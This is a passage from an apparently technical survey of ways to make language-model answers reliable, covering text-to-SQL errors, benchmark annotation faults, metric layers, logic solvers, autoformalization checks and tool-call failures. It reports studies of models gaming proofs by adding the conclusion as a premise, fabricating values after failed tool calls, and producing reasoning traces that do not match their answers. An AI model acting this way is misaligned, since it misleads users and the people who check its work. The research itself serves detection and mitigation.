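| Grounding: the query uses the wrong column, value, table or link between tables | It treats Monterey as a city when the question means the county | 53.9% | 64.7% |
| Operator: the query uses the right data but the wrong calculation or condition | It applies "before 2019" incorrectly and counts 0 medals instead of 4 | 43.2% | 32.0% |
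| Execution: the system produces no usable query or answer | It refers to a column that does not exist | 2.9% | 3.3% |

A grammar and an EXPLAIN check can prevent only some of the errors in the last row, though they can prevent a larger share in big databases with many similar names. When Mishra and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older model, on 1,000 questions about business databases, 47 of its 471 failures came from invalid column names and 38 from other execution errors. Preventing all 85 would still leave 386 failures.

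Asking a model to review its own query helps little. In tests by Gong and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, corrected 22 wrong queries this way and broke 21 correct ones. Their method gives the model specific warnings, for instance that a condition matches no rows or that a query uses more tables than it needs. With these warnings, the model corrected 66 wrong queries and broke 16 correct ones. A query that triggers no warnings can still be wrong.

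### Errors in the benchmarks

These studies count an answer as wrong when it differs from a reference query that a person wrote. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked the references in two standard benchmarks. An AI agent examined each example by running test queries, and SQL experts then reviewed everything it flagged and searched for similar errors elsewhere. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 76 of the 121 examples with public reference queries (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. The Spider maintainers have since updated the version of those queries that was audited.

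The errors are similar to those that models make. In more than half of the faulty examples in each benchmark, annotators misunderstood the data, for instance by treating everyone who had edited a post as its owner. Other queries did not match the question, for example by including boundary values that the question excluded. Some annotators got background facts wrong, such as taking "K-12", which includes kindergarten, to mean grades 1 to 12. Jin and colleagues also counted ambiguous questions as errors, and these made up 78 of the 263 faulty BIRD examples. The reference query for an ambiguous question may be reasonable, but it is unfair to mark every other reading wrong, as it would be for the question about second-quarter revenue in the North.

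To measure the effect on rankings, they corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, changing 48 of them, and tested 16 systems on both versions. A system called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh, and some systems moved by nine places. The two rankings correlated only weakly (0.32, where 1 means identical order). With 100 questions, each one is worth a percentage point, so small differences in the corrected ranking are not reliable either.

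An accuracy score therefore measures agreement with the reference queries. If the annotator made a mistake, a correct query loses a point and a query that repeats the mistake gains one. In the corrected sample, the system SFT CodeS-15B lost credit on two questions because it had left out the same keyword as the annotator and so counted duplicates.

Scores can also be too high because most tests compare results on a single database. SUM(gross - refunds) and SUM(gross) - SUM(refunds) both return 105 for the North in 2026-Q3, so a test limited to the North could not distinguish them. Jin and colleagues added rows to the databases behind six questions to expose wrong queries that had matched the expected results by coincidence.

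Breakdowns of errors have the same weakness. Mitra and colleagues drew their 153 database failures from BIRD Mini-Dev, so some of those failures may have been correct answers. Tian and Zhang attributed 41.3% of failures on the full BIRD set to misreading the database and 24.8% to misreading the question. They also used Mini-Dev, which they describe as containing only unambiguous, high-quality queries. The large share of grounding errors is still believable because several studies with different data support it, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

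Scoring software can also introduce errors. Mishra and colleagues found that a faulty text pattern in their own code had created an apparent gap of 4 to 10 percentage points between models from three companies. After they fixed it, all three scored between 52% and 53%.

### Ways to control the interpretation

Since no check on a finished query can establish what the user meant, designers either involve the user or limit which queries the model can choose:

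| Remedy | What it provides | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the user | A choice between readings that the system has noticed | Speed, and use without a person present |
| Showing the query in plain words | A way to spot the wrong period or measure | Protection for users who do not read it or cannot judge it |
| Approved metric definitions | The same formula every time the system uses a term | Answers to questions outside the definitions |
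| Fixed query templates | A query structure that someone has already checked | New kinds of question |
| Row-level provenance | The stored values behind a result | Easy inspection when a result depends on many rows |

**Asking the user.** A system can have the model write a query for each plausible reading of a question, run them all, and ask the user only if the results differ. It would get four different numbers for second-quarter revenue in the North, so it would ask about the period and about refunds. The method fails when the model doesn't write a query for the reading the user has in mind. Voting among several queries does not fix this, and Chermsirivatana and MacCormick suspect that weak models often agree on the same wrong result. Tian and Zhang accept that asking users is effective but note that it does not suit automated systems.

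**Showing the query.** The system can display a plain-language description of the query next to the answer, such as "gross minus refunds, North, July to September 2026". Software should generate this description from the query by fixed rules, because a description written by the model may not match the query it wrote. This works well for simple queries, but the description of a query with several nested steps may be as hard to check as the SQL.

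A metric layer, also called a semantic layer, is a list of business terms with an approved definition for each. A company might define net_sales as SUM(gross - refunds) and "second quarter" as July to September. The model then selects a metric, a period and a region, and software writes the SQL.

Ai (2026), in *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, tested a system of this kind on an insurance database. The model first quotes the relevant words from the question, and software matches them to approved terms. Software also lists and labels the permitted routes between tables. The model then fills in a JSON form that accepts only the terms and labels retrieved for that question, and software turns the form into a query. Software therefore controls details that models often get wrong. For example, the same table links people to policies as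 holders and as selling agents, so the query must include the code for the right role. The software also computes each total separately before combining them, because joining tables can repeat rows and count an amount twice.

Ai ran 38 questions three times each. The system with the metric layer gave 113 correct results, one refusal and no wrong results. The same model writing SQL directly gave 78 correct results and 29 wrong ones. Its other seven results matched the reference but came from queries that looked likely to fail on other data. The comparison favours the metric layer, because the direct version did not receive the definitions and Ai developed the software while looking at these questions. Ai also excluded six questions after seeing the results. Counting those six, the metric layer was correct in all three runs for 38 of 44 questions, and the direct version for 22.

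The model can still select the wrong approved term. If the company approves both gross and net sales, someone has to decide which one "revenue" means. A mistake in a definition also affects every answer that uses it, so whoever defines net_sales has to decide how to handle unknown refunds. Questions the approved terms don't cover get no answer until someone adds the terms they need. Ai cites a 2026 study by dbt, which makes such software, in which a minimal metric layer scored 72.7% overall, compared with 64.5% for direct SQL. The metric layer answered the questions its definitions covered but not the rest.

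**Fixed query templates.** An organisation can reuse queries that an expert has already checked. In Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025), in *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, software removes the specific values from past queries and keeps the rest as templates. For the sales table, a template might be:

```sql
SELECT gross - refunds FROM sales
WHERE region = [string] AND quarter = [string];
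```

A small classifier decides whether a new question fits a template. If it does, the model fills in only the blanks, and constrained decoding keeps the rest of the template unchanged. On BIRD questions that had a matching template, eight models reached 86% to 89% accuracy, compared with 51% to 80% when the prompt only included similar examples. Most of the remaining errors were wrong values in the blanks, such as an amount of 3539 entered as an account number. In the sales template, a model could still enter 2026-Q2 when the user meant the fiscal quarter.

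Errors in the benchmark also affect the accuracy figures. The templates have the same structure as BIRD's reference queries, so a template that repeats an annotator's mistake counts as correct. A company would face the same risk if its expert approved a faulty query.

A wrong template guarantees a wrong query. On BIRD, the classifier wrongly accepted a template for 11% of the questions that had no matching one. Jivani and colleagues also estimated that more than half of the requests executives at a large bank had sent to its database staff would match an earlier template. When no template matches, the system goes back to writing SQL freely. To guarantee that every query has an approved structure, it would have to decline those questions instead.

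**Row-level provenance.** Provenance is a record of which stored rows produced a result. For a total of 105 in 2026-Q3, the system could show the North's row with its values of 150 and 45, and mark the South's row as skipped because its refunds are unknown. A user who wanted the fiscal quarter would also notice a row labelled 2026-Q2. Software can collect this record without a model, so it is as reliable as the result. But it usually covers only the rows that the query selected. If a filter wrongly excludes a region, the record won't show the mistake, and an empty result has no rows to show. A count over the 8.6 million Chicago records may include more rows than anyone could read.

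### Following paths in a knowledge graph

Some organisations store facts in a knowledge graph, which consists of things and the labelled links between them. An invented example is:

North → managed by → Ada Lind → works in → Oslo

If a user asks where the manager of the North works, a model can answer by writing out the path in the graph from the North to its manager to the manager's workplace. Graph-constrained decoding ensures that this path exists. Software finds the North in the graph, lists every path from it up to a set number of links, and stores the paths in a trie. During generation, it masks any token that doesn't continue a stored path. Ai's system similarly lists the permitted routes between tables and lets the model choose only among them.

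The number of paths grows quickly with their length. If each item has 20 links, there are 400 paths of two links from any one item and 8,000 of three. Designers therefore set a low limit on path length, so a question that needs a longer path has no correct option. The grammar needs a "no suitable path" option for such questions.

The mask guarantees that every link in the path is in the graph, provided that the software lists the paths correctly. The path may still answer a different question. For example, the mask would also allow "North → founded by → Per Holm → works in → Bergen", even though the user asked about the manager. The software may also start from the wrong item if the graph contains two items called North. If the model writes its final answer freely after the path, the answer may include a city that is not in the path.

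A link may also be out of date or missing. The closed-world assumption matters for questions about totals and exceptions. If a user asks how many regions Ada Lind manages, one path is enough to establish that she manages at least one. To give the total, software has to query the graph and count all her links, and the count is correct only if the graph records every region she manages.

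## Answering through programs and logic solvers

A database query can filter, compare and add up stored rows. For longer calculations, or for conclusions that follow from written rules, a designer can have the model write a program or a set of logical formulas and let ordinary software work out the answer. The result is exactly what the program or formulas imply, but as with SQL, it may answer a different question from the one the user asked. Researchers have several ways to check a model's translation into logic, but each misses some errors.

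### From a question to a program

The approach dates from 2022 and 2023. Gao and colleagues proposed program-aided language models, in which the model writes its reasoning as a Python program and an interpreter runs it. Lyu and colleagues' Faithful Chain-of-Thought extended this to other formal languages. In Logic-LM and LINC, the model translates premises and a conclusion into formulas, and a solver determines whether the conclusion follows. According to *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), Logic-LM also sends the solver's error messages back to the model so that it can revise its formulas.

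Suppose a user asks by what percentage net sales in the North changed between 2026-Q2 and 2026-Q3. The model might write:

```python
q2 = net_sales("North", "2026-Q2")
q3 = net_sales("North", "2026-Q3")
print(round((q3 - q2) / q2 * 100, 1))
```

The designer wrote and tested the function net_sales. Here it returns 110 and 105, and the program prints −4.5. This result follows from the program and the data, as long as the interpreter and the function work and the program does not depend on anything that varies, such as the clock or a random number. If the model had divided by q3 instead, the interpreter would have printed −4.8 without reporting an error.

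A model can also bypass the data by writing 110 and 105 into the program from memory, or by writing a program that only prints −4.5. To prevent this, a designer can use a grammar that allows no numbers in the program except a few constants, such as 100, so every other figure must come from the lookup function.

### Leaving the last step to software

The guarantee disappears if the model writes out a plan and then states the answer itself. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely such answers follow the plan, using four tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from an intermediate structure. In one, the model marks six to eight items in a chemistry grading rubric as true or false, and the score is their weighted sum. The other structures are answers to sub-questions about a claim, a query over a table, and a step-by-step trace of a short program.

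After a model had produced a structure *m* and an answer *y*, the researchers edited the structure, for instance by flipping a rubric item, and asked for the answer again. If *C* is the fixed rule, and *m\** and *y\** are the edited structure and the new answer, a model passes a case only if:

*C*(*m*) = *y* and *C*(*m\**) = *y\**

Averaged over 12 open-weight models, the share of cases that met both conditions was about 18 to 24 percentage points lower than the share that met the first, except on the table task. There the gap was about 7 points because few answers matched the model's own query to begin with. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, had the widest gap. On program traces, its answer matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but it met both conditions in only 16%.

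Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models work out the output directly from the code, without using the trace. Because many of the edits introduced mistakes, a model that ignores the edited trace may still answer correctly, but the trace is then not evidence of how it reached the answer. Models were also generally less likely to follow an edit that corrected a mistake than an edit that introduced one. A doctor who corrects an item in a model's checklist therefore cannot assume that the model's conclusion will change.

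The researchers then gave eight of the models a tool that applied the fixed rule, so the model only had to pass the structure to it. In most cases the gap fell below 3 points. Some very small models still passed the rubric incorrectly, which left gaps of 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B. Telling models more firmly to follow the structure had inconsistent effects. The tests did not include commercial models, which may behave differently. A designer can avoid the problem by having software read the edited structure directly, so the model cannot change it.

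### What a solver decides

A logic solver determines whether a conclusion *c* follows from premises *A*₁ to *A*ₙ. It looks for a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false:

*A*₁ ∧ … ∧ *A*ₙ ∧ ¬*c*

If the solver finds no situation in which the premises and ¬*c* are all true, the formula is unsatisfiable and the conclusion *c* follows. Repeating the search with *c* in place of ¬*c* shows whether the premises rule the conclusion out. If both searches find a situation, the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. Many systems use an SMT solver, such as Z3, which can also handle numbers.

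Suppose the company requires a manager to review any region whose refunds exceed 40. For 2026-Q3, the solver can prove that a manager must review the North, whose refunds were 45. The South's refunds are unknown, so the solver finds possible situations in which a manager must review it and others in which no review is required, and it returns neither yes nor no. A database query for regions with refunds above 40 would leave the South out.

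If the South's refunds were known to be 10, the solver still could not answer yes or no, because the rule does not cover regions with lower refunds. A person who reads "if" as "only if" would expect the answer no. The solver uses only what the formulas state, so the designer has to decide whether the company meant "if" or "only if".

Software should first test whether the premises can all be true together, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. If one document puts the North's refunds at 45 and another puts them at 54, the solver can prove both that a manager must review the South and that no manager has to. A solver can also run out of time, in which case a system that fails closed gives no answer.

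### Certificates

Solvers are complicated programs and can contain bugs. A certificate is extra output that lets a much simpler program, the checker, confirm the verdict, so the solver no longer has to be a trusted component. When a formula is satisfiable, the certificate is the situation that the solver found, and the checker substitutes its values into the formula. When a formula is unsatisfiable, the certificate is a proof. For the North, it could run as follows:

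1. Assume that no manager has to review the North.
2. By the company's rule, if the North's refunds exceed 40, a manager must review it.
3. The North's refunds are 45, which exceeds 40.
4. A manager must therefore review the North, which contradicts the assumption.

The checker only has to confirm that each step is a premise, the assumption or a valid consequence of earlier steps. A faulty solver may fail to produce a proof, but a correct checker will reject any invalid proof it produces.

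In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every proof, whether a person or a model wrote it. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified reasoning, argues that a system keeps its guarantee when a model does the translation and such a kernel checks the result. If another model judges the result instead, correctness becomes probabilistic.

A checker should also list what a proof assumes. Lean, for example, lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) therefore counts a certificate as valid only if the kernel accepts it and it assumes only Lean's three standard axioms and any others the designer has openly declared.

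Some of those declared assumptions concern language. One of Koomullil's certificates blocks an answer if too many of its claims conflict with the retrieved evidence. Lean checks the calculation, but a separate model judges which claims conflict. In a test with planted contradictions, the system caught all of them and blocked 6.4% of the cases it should have let through. Koomullil describes this as computational verification, which establishes that a stated property holds for the given inputs but not that the answer is correct about the world.

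### One sentence, two formulas

A certificate covers the formulas but not the English sentences that the model translated into them. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gives the example "Every student read a book", which has two legitimate translations. It can mean that for every student there is some book that student read, or that there is one book that every student read.

- **Possibly different books:** ∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))
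- **The same book:** ∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

Suppose that Mia and Tom are the only students, *Dracula* and *Emma* are the only books, and each student has read just one of them:

| Book | Mia read it | Tom read it | Every student read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dracula* | Yes | No | No |
| *Emma* | No | Yes | No |

The different-books formula is true because each student has read a book, but the same-book formula is false because the students have not both read the same book. If Tom had also read *Dracula*, both formulas would be true, so a test on that data would not reveal that the model had chosen the wrong one.

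The choice also matters when the sentence is a premise. If a user asks whether Mia and Tom have read a book in common, the solver can correctly conclude from the same-book formula that they have, and from the different-books formula that there isn't enough information to tell.

Clark and Katz cite audits of existing translation datasets in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a model may choose one reading without any sign that others exist. It describes VERIMED, a system that screens each requirement for ambiguity before translating it.

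A translation also depends on its vocabulary. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Every student passed some exam". A model can correctly translate "passed some exam" as a single property of students, but the formulas then cannot represent which exam a student passed. Names in a formula carry no meaning for the solver, so someone has to record what each is meant to stand for. Brunello and colleagues also point out that a solver can reach the right answer from wrong formulas. High accuracy on a reasoning test therefore does not prove that the translations were faithful.

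### Checking a translation against a hand-built grammar

FOL-Proof, the system that Clark and Katz built, derives its own translations without a language model and compares them with the model's formula:

1. A parser analyses the sentence using the English Resource Grammar, a large description of English that linguists wrote by hand.
2. Software works out every permitted ordering of words such as "every", "a" and "not".
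3. Fixed rules turn each resulting reading into a formula.
4. Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of these, by checking that no situation makes one true and the other false.
5. The system accepts the formula if it finds a match. It rejects the formula only if it has searched all the readings it can handle and none match, and otherwise it abstains.

Clark and Katz used this as a gate for three sets of reasoning questions. Three small models translated the sentences, and ordinary software derived the answers. The gate let a question through only if FOL-Proof had accepted a translation of every premise and of the question itself. The table compares this with using the first translation that would run:

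| Question set | Answered without the check (%) | Correct when answered (%) | Answered with the check (%) | Correct when answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 89.8 | 85.2 | 25.5 | 100 |
| RuleTaker | 96.5 | 88.4 | 70.2 | 100 |
| PrOntoQA | 51.9 | 98.6 | 56.7 | 100 |

The accuracy is impressive, but the system declined to answer 30% to 75% of the questions. A single unconfirmed premise is enough to make it decline. On PrOntoQA, the check slightly increased the number of answers, because it could select a good translation from those the three models produced.

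These question sets use simple, artificial English, and the rules in step 3 also follow each set's conventions. Clark and Katz developed the rules with a language model's help and tested them partly on benchmark cases. The default rules do not cover words such as "must" and "may", so FOL-Proof would need extra rules before it could accept a translation of the company's rule about reviews. Abstentions are likely to be far more common on contracts or policies.

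FOL-Proof assumes that a speaker could mean any reading the grammar allows. For "Every student read a book", it accepts the formula for either reading, so it cannot check whether the model chose the intended one. In tests on the models' own translations, it accepted 52 formulas that differed from the reference. In 42 of these, the sentence had the form "As are not B" and FOL-Proof accepted "not every A is B", which is weaker than what people normally mean. In five others, it accepted "no A is B" for "some A is not B", which turns a statement about one thing into a statement about all of them. Clark and Katz regard the remaining five sentences as genuinely ambiguous.

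A designer could also use the list of readings to ask the user which one they mean, as with ambiguous database questions.

Clark and Katz also had the model try to repair 500 rejected translations, with three attempts at each. FOL-Proof accepted 4.8% of the results when they told the model only to try again, 22.8% when they gave it a short diagnosis of the error, and 62.6% when they showed it the permitted formulas. In the last condition, the model could largely copy those formulas. The software also showed it the readings closest to its rejected formula, which were not necessarily the ones the writer intended.

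### Translating there and back

Amrollahi and colleagues tested a check that needs no grammar and so can handle ordinary legal text. A model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. The rule passes if a solver finds the two formulas equivalent. If it fails, a model judges which of the three steps went wrong and redoes that step and any later ones, and the solver checks again, up to three times.

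They applied this to 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of rules passed at first, depending on the model and the legal code, and 79% to 86% passed after repair. When Claude diagnosed the failures in GPT's translations, the pass rates rose to 91% for traffic rules and 95% for wildlife rules.

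Some of this improvement was not in the formulas that a system would use. Claude blamed the third step in more than half of the diagnoses it made of its own translations, and redoing that step changes only the second formula. If the diagnosis is right, the original formula was already faithful and the repair removes a false alarm, but if it is wrong, the repair helps an unfaithful formula pass.

The check assumes that translation errors do not recur. If the first formula drops a condition, the English version made from it and the second formula will lack that condition too, so the two formulas agree and the rule passes. Amrollahi and colleagues looked for such errors by having a small language model compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. The model found a contradiction or no clear relation for about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed, but the researchers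 caution that it is unreliable on legal text.

One of the researchers judged 25 formulas without knowing which had passed the check. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the check rejects many good translations. The method also treats each rule separately, so it can miss an exception or a definition in another section. Amrollahi and colleagues advise having a qualified expert review even the formulas that pass before using them in safety-critical applications.

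### Valid proofs from the wrong premises

If a system rewards a model for completing proofs, the model might adjust the premises until a proof works. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested for this by giving GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, 303 logic problems to translate into Lean and prove.

When a model wrote both the formulas and the proof in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. Models usually reported that they could not find a proof instead of forcing one, even when the prompt told them which answer to prove. When it did not, 94% to 98% of their true-or-false answers were correct. In one condition, the prompt also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Unfaithful formulas then accounted for 35% of wrong answers, compared with 16% in the other conditions, but this amounted to only 17 cases.

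The problem was worse when one request produced the formulas and a second asked the model to add a proof without changing them. GPT-5 added its own premises in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues analysed 105 of these additions, and in 59 the model had declared the conclusion as a premise. Lean's kernel accepts such a proof because it is valid given its premises.

Comparing the two versions of the formulas reveals these additions. A designer can also prevent them by having software copy only the proof from the second response into the original file, and by rejecting any assumption not already in that file. The study relied only on an instruction not to change the formulas.

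DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the formulas at the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated premises at the first. One problem stated that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asked whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The model translated the premise as though it referred to the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial. The answer matched the official one. Comparing the two stages cannot reveal this kind of error, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed it. Their search started mainly from wrong answers and inconsistencies, so they may have missed other unfaithful translations that led to correct answers.

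### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks chatbot answers against a company's written policies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the defined business rules. The current documentation, AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, describes how it works:

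1. The customer uploads a document, and the service extracts logical rules and a list of variables from it.
2. The service produces a report that scores how well the rules cover the document and links each rule to the statements behind it.
3. The customer reviews the rules, writes test questions and corrects the policy.
4. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the text into values for the variables, and software checks these against the rules.

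The mathematical guarantee applies only to the comparison in the last step. Language models translate both the document and the answer into logic, and the customer is responsible for checking that the extracted rules match the document. If the service turns "within 30 days" into "after 30 days" and nobody notices, it will approve wrong answers with a valid proof.

*VERAFI* (2025), a paper on checking financial answers, reports that the service implements a method by Bayless and colleagues in which each rule has both a formal version and a plain-language one. People who do not read logic can review the plain version, but they rely on it meaning the same as the formal one. In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced tools that help customers improve a policy with less manual work. According to the notice,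 the quality of the results depends on how well the policy is defined.

Even with a correct policy, a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which the service may rate as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service also ignores text unrelated to the policy, so it cannot detect that an answer is off-topic.

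The advertised accuracy, which a third-party summary of the 2025 announcement gives as up to 99% "in detecting correct AI responses", is easy to misread. Suppose a chatbot produces 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. If the figure means that the service recognises 99% of correct answers, it approves 891 of them but might also approve any number of the wrong ones. If it means that 99% of all verdicts are right, up to 10 wrong answers could still be approved. In either case, "up to" means that 99% is the best result, not a minimum. Customers need to know what share of the approved answers is wrong, and they can measure this only with their own policies and questions.

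*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) shows why translation remains the weak point. The researchers, most of whom work at AWS, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 translate each text into logic ten times and grouped the logically equivalent translations. A group much larger than the rest was likely to be right, but when the translations were spread over several groups, the largest was not a reliable choice. They used these results to train a small model, which translated 44% of the examples in a standard test correctly on its first attempt and 55% correctly in at least one of ten attempts. These figures are for an experimental model, not the commercial service.

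The service returns findings, including "valid", "invalid", "translation ambiguous" and "too complex", for the developer's code to handle. It never blocks an answer. To fail closed, the code has to treat every result other than "valid" as unverified, along with any part of an answer that the policy's variables do not cover.

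## Choosing tools, handling failed calls and containing hostile data

Tools such as databases, program interpreters and logic solvers can help only if the model uses them when needed and gives them the right inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments. Software then runs the tool and adds the returned data to the model's input. A schema can guarantee that a call is well formed, but not that it is the right call or that it returns anything usable. The returned data may also contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction.

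### Well-formed calls that are still wrong

Suppose the sales assistant has two tools, net_sales and gross_sales, and each takes a region and a quarter. The model can make all of these errors without breaking the schema:

| Error | Example | What can exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| No call | Asked for net sales in the North in 2026-Q3, the model repeats 110 from earlier in the conversation | A mandatory call |
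| Needless call | Asked what "net sales" means, the model looks up a figure | A router that recognises such questions |
| Wrong tool | Asked for net sales, the model calls gross_sales and reports 150 | A router with a correct rule for the term |
| Wrong arguments | The user means the second fiscal quarter, but the model looks up 2026-Q2 | Nothing, because 2026-Q2 is a valid value |
| Stopping too early | Asked how net sales changed between two quarters, the model looks up one and guesses the other | A fixed procedure that includes both calls |
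| Unusable return treated as data | The tool returns null for the South, and the model reports sales of zero | A check on the return before the model sees it |

A mandatory call setting makes the model call a tool before it can answer, even when the question needs no lookup. The model may still answer without using the result. Typed arguments limit each input to permitted values, which rules out a misspelled region such as "Nrth" but not a valid quarter that is wrong for the question.

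A router is software that chooses a tool based on the question. A router with fixed rules might send every question containing "net sales" to the net_sales tool. A question about "revenue" wouldn't match any rule, so the router would have to decline it or let a model choose. Girrens and Wang (2026) tested a looser kind of matching in *SPA*. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, described the tools it needed, and software looked for installed tools with similar descriptions. About 75% of runs stopped because the software found no match. Stopping is safer than running the wrong tool, but only 14.1% of tasks were completed, compared with 53.0% when the model chose directly from the installed tools.

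Models that choose directly also make mistakes. In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, another small model, wrote short programs of tool calls for 97 tasks involving email, banking, messaging and travel. At least 22 of the programs broke no security rule but did not do what the user had asked. This count does not distinguish wrong tools from wrong arguments or missing steps.

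If the model writes all its calls as a program before any of them runs, software can check the program for missing calls. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the program into a map of every path it could take and test rules against that map. For the sales assistant, a rule could be:

AF(call_net_sales)

Every path must eventually call net_sales, so the software would reject a program that could finish without a lookup. In a test, the method caught all seven deliberately faulty programs. It cannot check facts that become known only when the program runs, such as who currently has permission to read a shared file.

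In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) moved more of the decisions into code for an assistant that writes investment briefings on 25 Korean companies. Code identifies the company, selects approved statements about it and checks the finished answer, while the model only words the answer. In 270 runs with three models, every rule the code enforced held. When they relied on prompt instructions alone, forbidden investment recommendations and internal details reached the reader. A separate safety filter also stopped these, but it refused so often that only 88 of 120 answers were useful, compared with all 120 when code enforced the rules. They fixed in advance which statements the code should select in each test scenario, so the results do not show how well it would choose for a new question.

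### When a call returns nothing usable

A tool can report an error, or it can report success and return something that isn't an answer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to both kinds of failure. Its benchmark has 1,024 questions about records in 16 invented company systems, such as account balances and stock levels. The software forced the model to call a tool, and every call failed in one of eight ways. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value that the returned data did not support, or if it declined for an invented reason, such as a nonexistent privacy policy.

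Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, gave dishonest responses in 14.10% of cases when the prompt told it to base its answer on the tool's result. That figure covers the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide. The rate depended mainly on whether the tool reported the failure:

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | error | 0.0 |
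| A timeout | error | 0.0 |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5 |
| No data | ok | 8.1 |
| A response without the necessary field | ok | 14.0 |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6 |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3 |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3 |

These rates combine errors of very different severity. If the tool returned no balance, both "The balance is $4,182.30" and "The balance is [REDACTED]" would count as dishonest, although the first would mislead the reader and the second would only be confusing. The rates were highest when the tool put something in the value's place, so some of the errors may come from simply repeating what the tool returned.

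Sethi and colleagues greatly reduced dishonest responses by instructing the model to begin each response with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. The rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. An instruction to check the result, with no named alternative to answering, reduced it only to 6.54%. Adding the status line to the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building assistants that use tools, reduced the rate from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the company systems that the researchers had held back for testing.

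Software can read the status line and withhold any answer marked FAILED. It should also withhold answers that lack the line, because between 45.8% and 49.1% of responses without it contained a fabricated value. Since every call in the benchmark failed, the results do not show how often a model would declare a failure when the value was good.

The status line is still an instruction that the model may not follow. It is more reliable to have software check the result before the model sees it. The software can check that the value is a number, belongs to the requested region and quarter, and is recent enough, and return an explicit error if any check fails. Sethi and colleagues expect this to reduce dishonesty but have not tested it. For the sales table, the tool would return marked_unknown for the South's net sales in 2026-Q3 and no_such_row for 2026-Q2, instead of null for both.

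The software can then display a fixed message without involving the model, so the model cannot invent a value after a failure that the check recognises. This does not help if the tool returns the wrong number in the right format.

### When the model prefers its own answer

A model may also reject a correct result. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open-weight mathematics models that write and run Python code while they reason. In one example, a model's reasoning gave 18 and its program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18. The researchers used a language model to classify the errors. In every combination of four models and four problem sets, at least 15% of wrong answers came from ignoring a correct result.

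Their remedy uses the model's confidence in its own code. If the code has *n* tokens, and *pᵢ* is the highest probability that the model gave to any token at position *i*, the confidence is:

*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

When *C* is above a chosen threshold, software instructs the model to accept the result. Otherwise, it instructs the model to reconsider its reasoning and code. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The method cannot guarantee a correct answer, because a model can be confident in code that solves the wrong problem.

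Always trusting the tool would also be a mistake, because the model may have used it badly. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked models the same exam questions twice, once using only memory and once using only tools. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions. Only the tool-based answer was right on 7.2% of all questions, only the answer from memory on 2.7%, and neither on 4.2%. When Qwen-2.5 72B's answers conflicted, the one from memory was right more often (11.6% of all questions, compared with 8.3% for the tool-based one).

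Those questions tested general knowledge and mathematics, which a model can learn in training. But a model's memory is not a valid source for a company's latest sales figures, so a faithful answer has to report what the query returned. The designer can therefore have software insert the figure instead of leaving the choice to the model.

### Instructions hidden in data

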